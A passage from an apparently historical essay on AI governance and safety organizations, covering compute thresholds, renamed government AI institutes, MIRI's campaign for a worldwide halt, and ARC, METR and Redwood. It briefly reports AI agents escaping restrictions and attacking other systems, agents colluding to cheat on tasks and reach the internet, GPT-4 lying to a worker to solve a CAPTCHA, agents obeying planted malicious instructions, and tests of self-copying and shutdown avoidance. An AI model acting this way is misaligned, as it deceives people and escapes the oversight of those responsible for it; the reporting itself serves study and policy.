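GovAI's research has moved from how AI races work to what a particular official or company should do next. Its researchers have designed ways for outsiders to check whether companies follow their own safety policies, and a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities.

A 2025 study by Luca Righetti shows what such a tool can do. A company might learn from a test that its model helps amateurs make viruses, but not how much this matters. Righetti estimated that if AI enabled another 10 percent of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent. That would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. The estimates are very uncertain, but a company can compare them with the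 cost of a safeguard.

GovAI has also broadened its research. Its researchers tested how much AI speeds up legal work and compared the cost of data centers in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Garfinkel now asks how to ensure that valuable AI systems are "developed quickly and adopted widely", whereas Dafoe had deliberately concentrated on extreme risks. Political opportunity probably explains part of this change, since GovAI planned at the end of 2024 to do more work for American policymakers. AI's growing effect on the economy is another reason.

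### Why regulate chips?

Governance researchers have developed the regulation of computing power, or "compute", further than almost any other tool. AI developers also need algorithms, data and skilled people, but algorithms are almost free to copy and impossible to take back once they spread. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explained why chips are easier to control. Chips are physical objects that regulators can count, and each can be in only one place at a time. Large groups of them need buildings and power supplies that are hard to hide. A few companies also dominate production. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features.

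Regulators can estimate how much computing a model will need before anyone knows what it will be able to do:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

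In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but developers might get 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would keep about 29,000 chips busy for 100 days and use as much electricity as a small city. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the European Union still applies extra rules to models above 10²⁵ operations.

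Since October 2022, the United States has also used its position in the supply chain to restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. CSET had published an influential paper on the importance of AI chips in 2020. Control over chips can be used for safety, through limits on training runs meant to catch any reckless developer, or to gain an advantage over one country through an export ban meant to slow it.

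Dafoe compared AI with nuclear weapons in his 2018 interview. In 1946 American planners looked for stages of nuclear production that a country would need only if it wanted a bomb, so that an international body could control those stages. Dafoe doubted that AI development had any such stages, because developers can easily turn a general-purpose system from a harmless task to a dangerous one. Chips are a physical bottleneck, as uranium is, but his objection still applies because the same chips can run a weather forecast or train a system for cyberattacks. Counting chips therefore doesn't show how they are being used, and MIRI's technical governance team is among the groups working on ways to verify their use.

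A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement would fall to an eighth in two years, and a developer could match the model that needed 29,000 chips with about 3,600, well below the reporting threshold. Lowering the threshold would cover that developer, but also many harmless projects. GovAI researchers forecast in 2025 that, even without a lower threshold, between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028.

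Developers have also found ways to improve a model without a larger training run. They can let it reason for longer on each problem, which uses more computing, but only after training, so a training threshold doesn't cover it. They can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which is called distillation.

Controlling chips does almost nothing to restrict the use of published models, because anyone can download them and run them on far fewer chips than it took to train them. In 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, compared leading models on tests of hacking ability. The downloadable Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released only 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Chinese companies might have been even closer without the export controls, so this doesn't show that the controls failed.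 But a lead of months leaves little time for the careful testing Dafoe had in mind.

Compute limits are therefore a good way to decide which developers deserve attention, but not which models are safe. They also depend on governments wanting to keep them. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are more powerful than the H100, to China in return for a share of the revenue.

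### Forethought returns to the broad questions

Forethought, a small research nonprofit based in Oxford, has gone back to the kind of questions Dafoe asked in 2018. *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) describes Forethought's subject as how to navigate "the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems". Forethought planned to spend between $4.1 million and $5.1 million in 2026, on a staff of 13 to 16.

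Forethought's best-known concern is that a few people could use AI to seize power. Coups have often failed because soldiers refused to fire on citizens, and Dafoe had warned that autonomous weapons would remove this protection. Alignment in the narrow sense of obedience wouldn't prevent this, because a perfectly obedient AI would also obey the plotters. Forethought wants companies to check their models for "secret loyalties", meaning hidden training that makes a model serve one person or group. It also studies how an AI should respond when a user asks for help in gaining power.

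Other parts of Forethought's agenda are more speculative. Its researchers ask whether people could make deals with an AI whose goals differ from theirs, to give it less reason to try to take over. They also study who should control resources in space and how much of the future today's generations should decide. Dafoe had included questions about values under "ideal governance", but Forethought treats them as more urgent because it assumes that superintelligence may arrive soon.

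### Two government institutes change their names

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England. The British institute said it existed to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI altogether. The US Commerce Department gave its institute a similarly broad remit, covering risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

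On February 14, 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle said the change would help protect citizens from people who would use AI against them, and presented it as part of the government's plan for economic growth. The institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office. Yet Kyle also said that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change".

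Kyle's announcement came three days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration at an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. The government probably wanted a name that would appeal to Washington and wouldn't sound hostile to business, since no new discovery about AI explains the timing.

Kyle was mostly right that the work wouldn't change. *A genealogy of AI safety* treats the institute's tests of cyberattacks as evidence of a new direction, but the institute had already published tests of hacking ability, chemistry, biology and autonomous behavior in May 2024. In December 2025 it was still studying all of these, as well as safeguards and AI's influence on people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The AI Security Institute describes itself in its *Frontier AI Trends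 Report* as "dedicated to AI safety and security research". The clearest loss is its work on bias, which in early 2024 had included reporting biased results from image generators.

Alignment research grew after the institute dropped "safety" from its name. In July 2025 the institute and its partners launched The Alignment Project, with £15 million for outside researchers. This funding went beyond the threats from criminals and hostile states that Kyle had emphasized, since alignment is a problem even when neither is involved.

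The institute's work on cyberattacks has become more alarming because the models have improved. In April 2026 a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. The institute was founded to prevent surprise, so it would have needed to run these tests whichever name it used.

The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said innovators would no longer be limited by such standards. CAISI kept the job of testing models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with companies, but its remit no longer included individual rights. Earlier that year, *Wired* had reported that new instructions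 to the institute's outside partners left out "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and included a request to reduce "ideological bias".

Unlike its predecessor, CAISI was also to assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign regulation that would burden American companies. Its September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek combined these tasks with the old ones. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. This is useful safety research, but CAISI also compared the models' cost and performance and measured how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI was ahead.

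Both institutes can tell a government what a model is able to do, which addresses one of the main gaps Dafoe saw in 2018. But they were not given the power to make a company wait for the results before releasing a model.

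## 2017–2026: MIRI gives up its research plan and campaigns for a halt

MIRI wants governments to have that power and to use it on every AI company in the world at once. It had no such plan in 2017, when it was still trying to work out how to build a safe superintelligence and had begun hiring programmers.

In a history on its website, MIRI says that trends in AI funding and progress had made its leaders more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. Jessica Taylor left that year, and MIRI put aside the machine learning program she had led. It kept working on agent foundations, but it put most of its effort into new projects that involved writing a lot of software.

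Nate Soares outlined these projects in November 2018. In the most ambitious one, MIRI hoped to find a different way to build AI, whose workings people could follow from the start. Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its many numbers so that it gives better answers, and nobody decides what the final numbers mean. Soares called the general aim "deconfusion", which meant getting researchers to the point where they could think about a subject such as optimization without constantly talking nonsense.

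### Secret research and its failure

Soares also announced that MIRI would keep its results private by default, releasing a finding only if someone made a case that doing so would help safety. His main reason was that a clearer understanding of how minds work might help people build a dangerous AI as well as a safe one. He thought this worry was already slowing MIRI's researchers, who avoided new ideas because they hadn't yet worked out where those ideas might lead. If everything stayed private at first, they could think freely and consider the dangers later. They would also save time explaining unfinished work to outsiders.

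With this policy, MIRI gave up one of the main advantages it had seen in mathematics in 2013, that outside experts could quickly engage with the work. Donors now had to trust MIRI's own opinion of its progress.

According to MIRI's 2024 strategy, Soares wrote in December 2020 that the research push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. In a discussion of the 2025 fundraiser, MIRI staff said the push had yielded "(essentially) nothing". MIRI's spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, and fell to $5.4 million in 2022.

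Organizations rarely admit failure this openly. MIRI's two most prominent researchers had staked their reputations on the work, no funder had demanded the admission, and ChatGPT would not be released for another two years. New evidence therefore explains the end of the research push better than money or political opportunity does. That evidence was MIRI's own lack of results, not a discovery about AI. Because MIRI kept the work private, outsiders can't tell whether the ideas were bad or MIRI stopped too soon.

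### Yudkowsky predicts defeat

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for another plan while supporting its old research on a smaller scale and debating with other alignment researchers. On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls the post ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but Yudkowsky meant most of it. He thought it was obvious that humanity wouldn't solve alignment, and that people working on it should therefore aim to improve the odds a little without expecting to win.

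Yudkowsky proposed measuring this "dignity" by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival:

dignity = log₂(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that humanity survives, and each doubling of the odds adds one unit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 percent therefore scores about the same as raising it from 50 to 67 percent. The scale gives people a reason to keep working when success looks very unlikely, but it's a poor guide to choosing between projects, since the second increase adds about 170 times as much to the chance of survival. Yudkowsky also used the idea to argue against desperate schemes. He argued that people who adopted a hopeful assumption because they would otherwise be doomed would stop making useful plans for the real world.

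In June he published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons for his pessimism. The central one was his old argument that nobody can learn to control a superintelligence by trial and error. He added that even a laboratory that controlled its AI on the first try would have to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one, probably using its own AI.

According to its 2024 strategy, MIRI had long considered a worldwide halt so hard to arrange that it placed much more hope in using an aligned AI to stop the spread of dangerous ones. The halt it now campaigns for would also stop that spread, but governments would enforce it.

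### Three reasons for turning to politics

Malo Bourgon became MIRI's chief executive in October 2023 and published its new strategy in January 2024. The strategy had three objectives: an international agreement to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI, communication with a broad audience, and research. Bourgon expected policy and communications to take priority over research. He thought these efforts were "very unlikely to save us" but more likely to succeed than any other plan MIRI knew of.

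One of his reasons was that MIRI had lost hope in technical work. MIRI thought the whole alignment field had made little progress compared with what was needed, and that most researchers were either working on something other than the central difficulties or assuming them away. This explains why MIRI gave up its research plan, but MIRI had already lost hope by 2020, so it does not explain the turn to politics in 2023.

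Another reason was that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind the early versions of ChatGPT, impressed some of the staff more than they had expected. They began to think that developers might need few or no further breakthroughs to build a world-destroying AI. In a fall 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate of the time until AGI was 9 years. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one estimate of 52. The surprise made the problem more urgent, but it had less effect on people who already had short timelines. Urgency alone could also have justified a last effort at research.

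Interest from the public and officials best explains why MIRI chose politics. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that governments should shut down all large AI training runs indefinitely. The article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). Late that year Bourgon attended a Senate forum on AI, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. Bourgon wrote that at the beginning of the year MIRI would not have predicted this level of interest.

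MIRI abandoned its old plan because the work had failed, and adopted a new one when a political opportunity appeared. It took longer to change how it described itself. The *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023) for the Senate forum still introduced MIRI as a research nonprofit that studied "the technical challenges involved in making smarter-than-human AI systems safe".

Lisa Thiergart, who worked on research at MIRI, disagreed with the new priorities in a footnote to the strategy. Thiergart accepted a short push on communications and policy but thought that in the longer run MIRI was best at research. Thiergart wanted MIRI to study questions that regulators needed to answer, such as how to write safety standards based on measurements, and to hire more people to run experiments. Thiergart also wanted to persuade government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies with technical evidence,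 rather than the public with philosophical arguments, and didn't expect much regulation within one to three years.

MIRI adopted part of this advice when it started a technical governance team in 2024. Bourgon had said in the January strategy that MIRI would continue its alignment programs and expand its research team. But in June 2024 MIRI announced that the agent foundations team was leaving to work independently, because Soares and Yudkowsky had become steadily more pessimistic that the team's research would produce results in time.

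### From public alarm to a worldwide halt

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, set out the new theory of change in May 2024. MIRI would alarm the public and persuade policy advisers, especially those with experience in national security. They would influence elected officials, who would pass strict laws and negotiate an agreement with other major powers. Inspectors would then enforce a halt until somebody knew how to build superintelligence safely.

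Duleba planned to attract people's attention through interviews and social media, then direct them to books and websites containing the full argument. She admitted that it was hard to measure which of these worked. The bigger difficulty is keeping the public alarmed for as long as a treaty takes to negotiate. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* reports that extinction was a major topic in 2023, but that people stopped discussing it once they began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

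MIRI's plan also depends on alarmed voters changing what politicians do. MIRI expects ordinary bargaining to weaken most safety bills, so Duleba argued that officials would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that the alternative was everyone's death, "including their children". MIRI therefore refuses to soften its message, even though allies have advised it to. But MIRI also wants to reach the public because politicians like to please voters, and a politician who votes for a ban to please voters, without understanding the issue, might later trade it away.

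Senator Bernie Sanders is the clearest example of a politician who has acted. Yudkowsky and Soares briefed him on superintelligence in early 2026, according to *MIRI Newsletter 125*, 4o4-ai's summary of a MIRI bulletin. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. The bill faces "long odds" in a Republican Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). MIRI can do little about this directly because its tax status limits its lobbying.

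An American ban would also not stop other countries. MIRI's plan needs the United States and China to agree, which is probably its weakest part. MIRI has compiled Chinese statements going back to 2017 to show that China is willing to discuss global rules, and the two countries began a dialogue on AI in September 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. But letting a rival's inspectors into its data centers would be a much bigger step for either country than agreeing to talk.

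### How the halt would work

MIRI's technical governance team has tried to show that governments could enforce a halt. In May 2025 it published a research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which considers four futures. In the first, governments regulate AI lightly, as they do today. In the second, the United States races to build superintelligence in a national project and uses it to control the technology worldwide. In the third, countries hold each other back through threats of sabotage. The team judged the risk of catastrophe acceptable only in the fourth, where countries build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous AI work, and then use it.

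The team drafted the necessary treaty that November. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²², but people could keep using safe existing AI applications. The threshold for the ban is a hundredth of the one at which President Biden's order had required companies to report a run.

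Countries would have to put any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in a facility that inspectors could monitor. The limit is this low so that small hidden clusters would be too slow to matter. Sixteen H100s working at 40 percent of their theoretical speed perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold but about five years to reach the threshold for the ban.

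Sixty such clusters connected over the internet could in principle reach 10²⁴ operations in a month, though slow connections would limit them in practice. The MIRI Technical Governance Team discussed this kind of cheating on its *MIRI TGT Blog* in April 2026, and other posts there cover covert national projects and countries that refuse to sign. Scher (2025) also conceded in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless uses of chips from dangerous ones.

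Better algorithms are a more serious problem than hidden chips. In December 2025 the team estimated that the computing needed to match an existing model's abilities might fall as much as 60-fold in a year. At that rate, after about 14 months developers could match the results of a 10²⁶-operation run with fewer than 10²⁴ operations, which the ban would not cover. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Such research is harder to detect than chips because scientists can develop ideas anywhere. The halt would require governments to monitor what scientists think about and share, which is much more intrusive than monitoring data centers.

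Countries that stay outside the agreement might have to be stopped by force. In his *TIME* article, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data center. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* lists this among the proposals that made him controversial. All treaties with serious penalties depend on a threat, but this threat would be credible only if governments feared superintelligence more than war.

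In *New report*, a forum discussion of the draft, one participant answered the complaint that the draft has no plan for ending the halt by saying that it sets up an international body that can change the rules as knowledge improves. This explains who would decide, but not how researchers would make progress on aligning advanced AI while much AI research was illegal. Soares and Yudkowsky don't think humans at their present level of intelligence should attempt alignment at all. They would rather use the halt to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the enhanced people. Wei Dai holds much the same view.

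Some researchers outside MIRI also think political will matters more than any research result. *The current bottleneck is political will* cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent if the world's efforts stayed about the same, and about 7 percent under a strong, enforced international agreement with a slowdown. Greenblatt later lowered the estimated difference. The figures are one researcher's judgment and don't account for how unlikely such an agreement is.

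If governments won't halt AI now, MIRI asks them to at least prepare the off switch, so that they could act quickly if they changed their minds after a disaster. This is the most practical part of the plan, because it doesn't depend on anyone already sharing MIRI's view of the extinction risk. Chip tracking and tested legal powers would also help a government that wanted only a short pause.

### The book, the budget and the fundraiser

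MIRI's largest communications project was the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published on September 16, 2025. It argues that developers "grow" an AI through training instead of crafting it piece by piece, so they can't choose what it will want, and that a superintelligence made this way would pursue strange goals that have no place for people. In an interview for *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), Yudkowsky accepted that the tone might put some readers off, but said someone had to say what was happening "and then see how the world responds".

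The book reached number 7 on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and its admirers included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Reviewers disagreed sharply about it. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but in late 2025 MIRI wrote that it was too early to know whether they would act. MIRI spent far more on the book than it earned from sales.

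That December MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, a test of whether donors would fund its new strategy. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and end it with $10 million. It wanted two years of reserves, so it set a target of $6 million, including up to $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

MIRI's 2025 fundraiser was its most successful, though it reached 57 percent of its target, according to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). It raised $3.4 million, of which about 350 donors gave $1.8 million and matching funds made up the rest. Most of the donations arrived in the last week of the year. Earlier supporters gave 62 percent of the money and 195 new donors gave the rest, so many earlier supporters kept giving after MIRI stopped doing the research they had once funded.

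Two people then gave far more than all the other donors combined. An anonymous donor contributed $2.9 million in early 2026, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave $10 million. These gifts can't have caused MIRI's change of strategy, which it had chosen more than two years earlier. But small donors alone would have covered less than 25% of MIRI's annual spending, and it still depends on a few rich people as much as it ever did.

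Potential donors also asked for evidence that MIRI could succeed. A staff member replied that MIRI's record offered little evidence, because it planned to try things it had never tried, but that the book had shown it could change direction and do well at something new.

MIRI's budget shows how thorough the change was. For 2026 it projected spending about $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. According to a footnote, the research figure includes most of the governance work. MIRI still funds what it calls "a small amount" of technical alignment research, much less than the budget headings alone might suggest. The communications team had about seven full-time employees, including Soares and Yudkowsky.

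Measured by budget, staff and published work, MIRI's change is among the most complete of any AI safety organization. But the official goal in its *Transparency and Financials*, to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has "a positive impact", is almost the same as in 2013. MIRI now believes it can best serve that mission by preventing anyone from building such an AI for the foreseeable future.

### Other campaigns

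The Future of Life Institute moved toward supporting a ban. On March 22, 2023, eight years after its open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI, it published another asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted governments to step in if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, but no laboratory paused. Elon Musk signed, though he had registered a new AI company that same month. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, and he wrote his *TIME* article to say so.

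In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, rather than a pause of a fixed number of months. Its new statement said the prohibition should last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could build superintelligence safely and "strong public buy-in". Scher and colleagues quote these conditions in a shorter version of their draft agreement. Scientists could in principle meet the first condition, although they would have to agree on what counts as proof. Under the second, the public could refuse superintelligence even if it were safe.

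The Future of Life Institute could afford large campaigns because Vitalik Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had given it tokens valued at about $665 million in 2021. In March 2026 it joined trade unions, Christian groups and child-safety campaigners in backing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the kind of coalition-building that Duleba had said MIRI would leave to others. Such a coalition can reach people who care mainly about jobs or children, but its members may settle for laws that protect jobs and children and do nothing about superintelligence. After world leaders discussed the AI race at the United Nations that September, the institute's Aguirre welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination in *Statement* (2026), but wanted practical measures as well.

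The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, asked for much less and got more powerful signatories. Its May 2023 statement was a single sentence, which began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which was easy because it didn't commit them to anything. But it made extinction a respectable subject for officials, and MIRI quotes it when making its own case to the public.

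ControlAI grew out of Conjecture, a company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded in London in 2022 to do alignment research with money from investors and, eventually, customers. Conjecture's main idea was to build AI that worked through problems in limited, humanlike steps that people could check. Andrea Miotti, who led Conjecture's policy work, founded ControlAI in 2023, when the British government was preparing the summit at Bletchley Park.

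ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* says the organization now aims to prohibit the development of superintelligence. ControlAI concentrates on lawmakers, and by December 2025 scores of British parliamentarians had joined its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Its supporters can count signatures, so its progress is easier to check than MIRI's effect on public opinion, but a signature is a much weaker commitment from a politician than a vote. In the opinion article *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another "warning shot", a serious accident that falls short of catastrophe.

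MIRI and Conjecture both started with technical research and later produced people who campaigned for a halt. Researchers had also begun to campaign at organizations that never had a technical program, so failed technical research can't be the only cause of the shift. The common factor was the sudden public interest in AI in 2023, which made asking for a halt seem worth the effort.

### MIRI's campaign in 2026

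In 2026, MIRI began to look more like a campaign group and less like an institute. It launched AI StopWatch, a daily news service that covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content as well as extinction. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) explains that readers who come for the other topics may then consider its views on long-term risk. Others in the field had reasoned similarly when they adopted the broader term "AI safety" in 2015. MIRI has not softened its demand, though, and it also published an article in *The Hill* asking the US government to lead a worldwide halt.

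MIRI's governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a major machine learning conference, and started a fellowship to train others in the same kind of research. In 2024, MIRI had said it would not invest in protests. It still left protests to others, but in June 2026 it invited supporters to a march in San Francisco.

Outside events did more to spread MIRI's message than its own work did. Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their restrictions and attacked other companies' systems. Also that summer, about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help pace AI development, according to a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). MIRI then wrote in a post that the global conversation on AI had begun.

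Coxon's resignation also started an argument about whether others should follow. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes a tactic known as SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", in which worried employees leave AI companies and warn the world. He wants to keep a fallback in which the more careful companies build powerful AI first, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before a rival catches up. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) answered that this fallback is in practice the same plan as openly racing to dominate the world, only pursued more politely. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that anyone who helps build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

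The disagreement is about whether a worried researcher has more influence inside a company or outside it. Coxon got more public attention by leaving than most safety researchers have had by staying. But each further resignation will probably have less effect, and a company still loses a careful employee each time.

In November MIRI and the agency Don't Panic launched an advertising campaign in cinemas and on billboards. Its website, *Do not accept*, presents the dangers of AI as terms and conditions that the public never agreed to. In *rcc's Shortform* on LessWrong, rcc (2026) complained that the film doesn't define superintelligence or explain why it would kill anyone, and that viewers might confuse it with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Another commenter thought the film was fine because many people already distrust AI companies. The criticism is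 serious for MIRI because its theory of change requires people to understand the danger, not merely feel uneasy.

### Would good news about alignment discredit MIRI?

One commenter on the January 2024 strategy warned that MIRI was tying its credibility to the claim that alignment is extremely hard. If researchers seemed to make progress in the next few years, the public would stop believing MIRI, even if the progress wasn't real, because most people couldn't tell. MIRI might then be unable to switch to other arguments about AI risk.

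Defenders replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that if it turned out to be wrong about alignment, people *should* trust it less and trust the groups that had been right. Someone on MIRI's side added that its public case didn't rest entirely on the claim that alignment was unlikely to be solved in time, and that some of its staff were more hopeful than Soares and Yudkowsky. But this person would be much less keen on government intervention if alignment were likely to be solved in time, and so thought it would be dishonest to leave the claim out.

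This is a good answer about honesty, but it doesn't remove the practical danger of losing credibility. People can already point to chatbots that usually understand what users want and do it as apparent progress. Another commenter called this a surprise for MIRI, whose early thought experiments often featured machines that took wishes disastrously literally. In 2026 the escapes at OpenAI gave people a reason to doubt that helpful behavior meant reliable control. In their review of the year since the book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe groups of agents coordinating to cheat on tasks and gain access to the internet. The warning about credibility has therefore not had a fair test, which would take a year or two of AI improving without such incidents.

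MIRI's critics also say that its predictions are too vague to test. A commenter on its communications plan complained that it had offered few forecasts about the years before a catastrophe. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a similar complaint about the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. All three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they would lose a great deal from a halt. MIRI's defenders compared its position to that of climate scientists, who can predict the temperature in 2100 better than the weather in two months. A critic pointed out that climate scientists also predict the temperature in 2040, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next week. The critic is right that a sound theory usually has some consequences that people can check early. MIRI would be more persuasive if it said in advance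 which results would change its mind.

Another objection is that MIRI gave up on conceptual research too soon. One commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. Nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until Einstein showed that they didn't need it. Such a field can look hopeless from outside until shortly before someone finds the right idea. The commenter thought a solution within ten years was possible and wanted more people to develop their own approaches.

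A reply agreed with most of this, and nothing in MIRI's strategy rules it out. The disagreement is largely about time. If AGI was about nine years away, as the median researcher at MIRI thought in 2023, a breakthrough that took ten years would come too late. A halt would give such research the time it needs, so the two plans are less opposed than they seem. The agent foundations researchers also continued their work without MIRI, which limited the field's loss.

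The objection is stronger as a criticism of how MIRI used its skills. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the strategy, a supporter of the change asked whether people MIRI had hired for their technical knowledge could do policy work, a concern close to Thiergart's. MIRI responded mainly by hiring different people. Many organizations can run advertisements and brief senators, but in 2017 very few were willing to pay mathematicians to think about superintelligence for years without a product or a deadline.

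## 2019–2026: Technical nonprofits revise their aims

Other researchers still thought technical work could succeed. In April 2021, four months after Soares wrote that MIRI's research push had largely failed, Christiano said in *Announcing the alignment research center* (2021) that he was now working full-time on a new nonprofit for "intent alignment research".

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had only two researchers at the start of 2022, but its goal was ambitious. According to its job advertisement, *ARC is hiring!*, it wanted alignment methods that would keep working however far developers scaled up machine learning and however the resulting models worked internally.

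ARC's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* illustrated its main problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI can predict what the vault's cameras will show under a given plan, and its owners choose a plan whose predicted video shows the diamond in place. A thief could defeat this check by taping a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The AI might well know about the photograph, because knowing helps it predict the video, so its owners would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

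They could train the AI to answer such questions on cases where they already know the answer. But an AI could get all of these right either by reporting what it knows or by predicting what a person watching the video would believe. The two approaches give different answers only when people are misled by the video, and then nobody can supply the correct answer for training. ARC wanted a training method that would always produce an AI that reports what it knows. In early 2022 it held a competition that drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but nobody solved the problem.

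Meanwhile, language models were becoming capable enough to be worth testing for dangerous abilities. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI, started an evaluation project at ARC in 2022. The next year, OpenAI and Anthropic let the project test GPT-4 and Claude before release. The testers checked whether a model could get money, copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. GPT-4 couldn't, though in one test it told a freelance worker that it had poor eyesight to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA.

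In December 2023 the project became a separate nonprofit called METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research). METR gave up hope of finding a method that works for every possible model and set out to learn what current models can do. ARC's mission is still "to align future machine learning systems with human interests", according to *What is the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s research agenda?*, and its theorists now look for mathematical explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does. Christiano left ARC in 2024 to become head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute.

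### Redwood stops assuming that alignment will work

Redwood Research, which also began in 2021, wanted to practice alignment on existing language models. In its first large project, it trained a model to reject any story continuation in which someone got hurt. The injuries stood in for a catastrophe, so Redwood wanted failures to be extremely rare. Training the model on examples that had fooled it made it harder to fool, but people with good tools could still find failures. Redwood later wrote in a note added to its report that the tone had been too positive for such weak results. Its early attempts to explain what happens inside small language models were also disappointing.

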